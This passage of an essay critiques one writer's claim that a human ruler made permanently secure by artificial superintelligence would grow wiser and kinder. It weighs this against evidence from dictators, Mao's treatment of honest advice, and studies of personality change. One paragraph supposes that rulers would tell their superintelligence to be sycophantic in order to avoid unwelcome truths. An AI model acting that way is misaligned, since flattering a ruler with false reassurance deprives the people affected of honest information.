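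The political scientist Jun Koga Sudduth (2017) found something similar in data on modern dictators, who tended to purge powerful officials when the risk of a coup was temporarily low. They acted out of fear, but waited until it was safe. Permanent security might remove that motive, but a ruler who had only just become secure would still have his old fears and could now act on them safely.

Some secure rulers have chosen to give up power. Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the king of Bhutan, was popular and faced no serious challenge when he prepared his country for democracy and abdicated in 2006, though many of his subjects would have preferred him to stay. But in the early 1990s, during his reign, about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people left Bhutan, many because officials forced them out. The government feared that they would overwhelm the majority's culture. Like Leopold, he treated one group of his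 subjects far better than another, and a measure of his average kindness would hide that difference.

### An honest adviser and a ruler who won't listen

Herd uses Mao Zedong as an example of ignorance. Mao's campaign to kill sparrows because they ate grain helped insects multiply, and local officials exaggerated their harvests while people starved. Accurate reports would have helped, but Mao did receive an honest one. In 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter about the failures of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's plan for rapid growth. Mao dismissed Peng and started a campaign against anyone who shared his views. The famine, which killed tens of millions of people, continued for about two more years.

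Mao was ignorant partly because he punished people for informing him. Herd might say, plausibly, that Mao punished Peng because he saw him as a threat, and that a secure ruler could safely listen. An ASI also can't be frightened into silence, as officials were after Peng's dismissal. But a ruler can change its instructions, and Herd contradicts himself about whether rulers would do so to avoid unwelcome truths. In the main text of his essay, he says that the sort of person who would seize control is unlikely to deceive himself deliberately. In a note, he says that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this will lead rulers to tell their ASI to be sycophantic.

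### After a century in charge

Herd's boldest claims are about what happens over decades or centuries. He expects most rulers, after long reflection with an honest ASI, to settle on something like libertarian utilitarianism, leaving people free and trying to make their lives go well while keeping plenty for their own projects. One commenter compared Herd to a Christian who can't imagine that anyone would live forever and never try worshipping God.

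The same commenter argued that comfort breeds complacency. People often improve because something in their lives hurts, but they try entertainment first, and a ruler with ASI would never run out of it. The commenter also gave the example of a three-year-old ruler, whom few people would expect to grow up well if he got whatever he asked for, faced only the difficulties he requested, and matured only if he asked to.

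Herd's optimism depends partly on there being plenty of time. Suppose that each day the ruler has a one in 10,000 chance of asking the ASI to help him become wiser. After ten years there is only about a 31% chance that he has asked, but after a century it is about 97%. The commenter's objection is that he might make some other request first that closes off this path, for instance by having the ASI alter his mind so that he never doubts himself. If he has a fixed chance of each request every day, then

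chance that he asks for wisdom first = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the daily chance that he asks for wisdom and *b* the daily chance that he closes off the path. If *b* is three times *a*, he has a 25% chance of becoming wiser, however many centuries he rules. Nobody knows either number, but extra time helps only if the ruler's mistakes remain reversible.

In his reply, Herd wrote that he didn't expect anyone to change their values. He thinks an average person's existing values, combined with great power and intelligence, would produce good results. This is easier to defend than his original claim, but it gives up the idea that secure power purifies people. It also makes the choice of ruler more important. Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but agrees that such people are overrepresented among the powerful.

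Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people and found that they expected to change less in the next ten years than people ten years older reported having changed in the past ten. That fits Herd's view that character is less fixed than we think. Many studies have found that adults, on average, become more agreeable and responsible as they age. One common explanation is that jobs, marriages and children require them to. A ruler on whom nobody could make demands might not improve in this way.

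The evidence on people with power covers decades at most. Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden (2015) found that economic growth tended to suffer the longer a dictator stayed in office, especially in Africa and the Middle East. They suspected that the dictators became more corrupt, but growth is an indirect measure of character. None of these rulers was secure in Herd's sense, either. Even Louis XIV, who reigned for 72 years, aged and died, and he had no adviser who knew more than everyone else alive. No study of people can show what someone would want after three hundred years of absolute safety.

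Researchers could learn something about the first few years of secure power, for example by giving some people a position that nobody could take from them for several months, giving others a position they might lose, and comparing both groups with people who had no position. The first years may also matter most. By Herd's own account, a person who has just won a race for control of ASI has been through the kind of competition that makes people worse. He would then be free to decide what to do with the rivals he had beaten, and if he had them killed and regretted it fifty years later, he could not bring them back.
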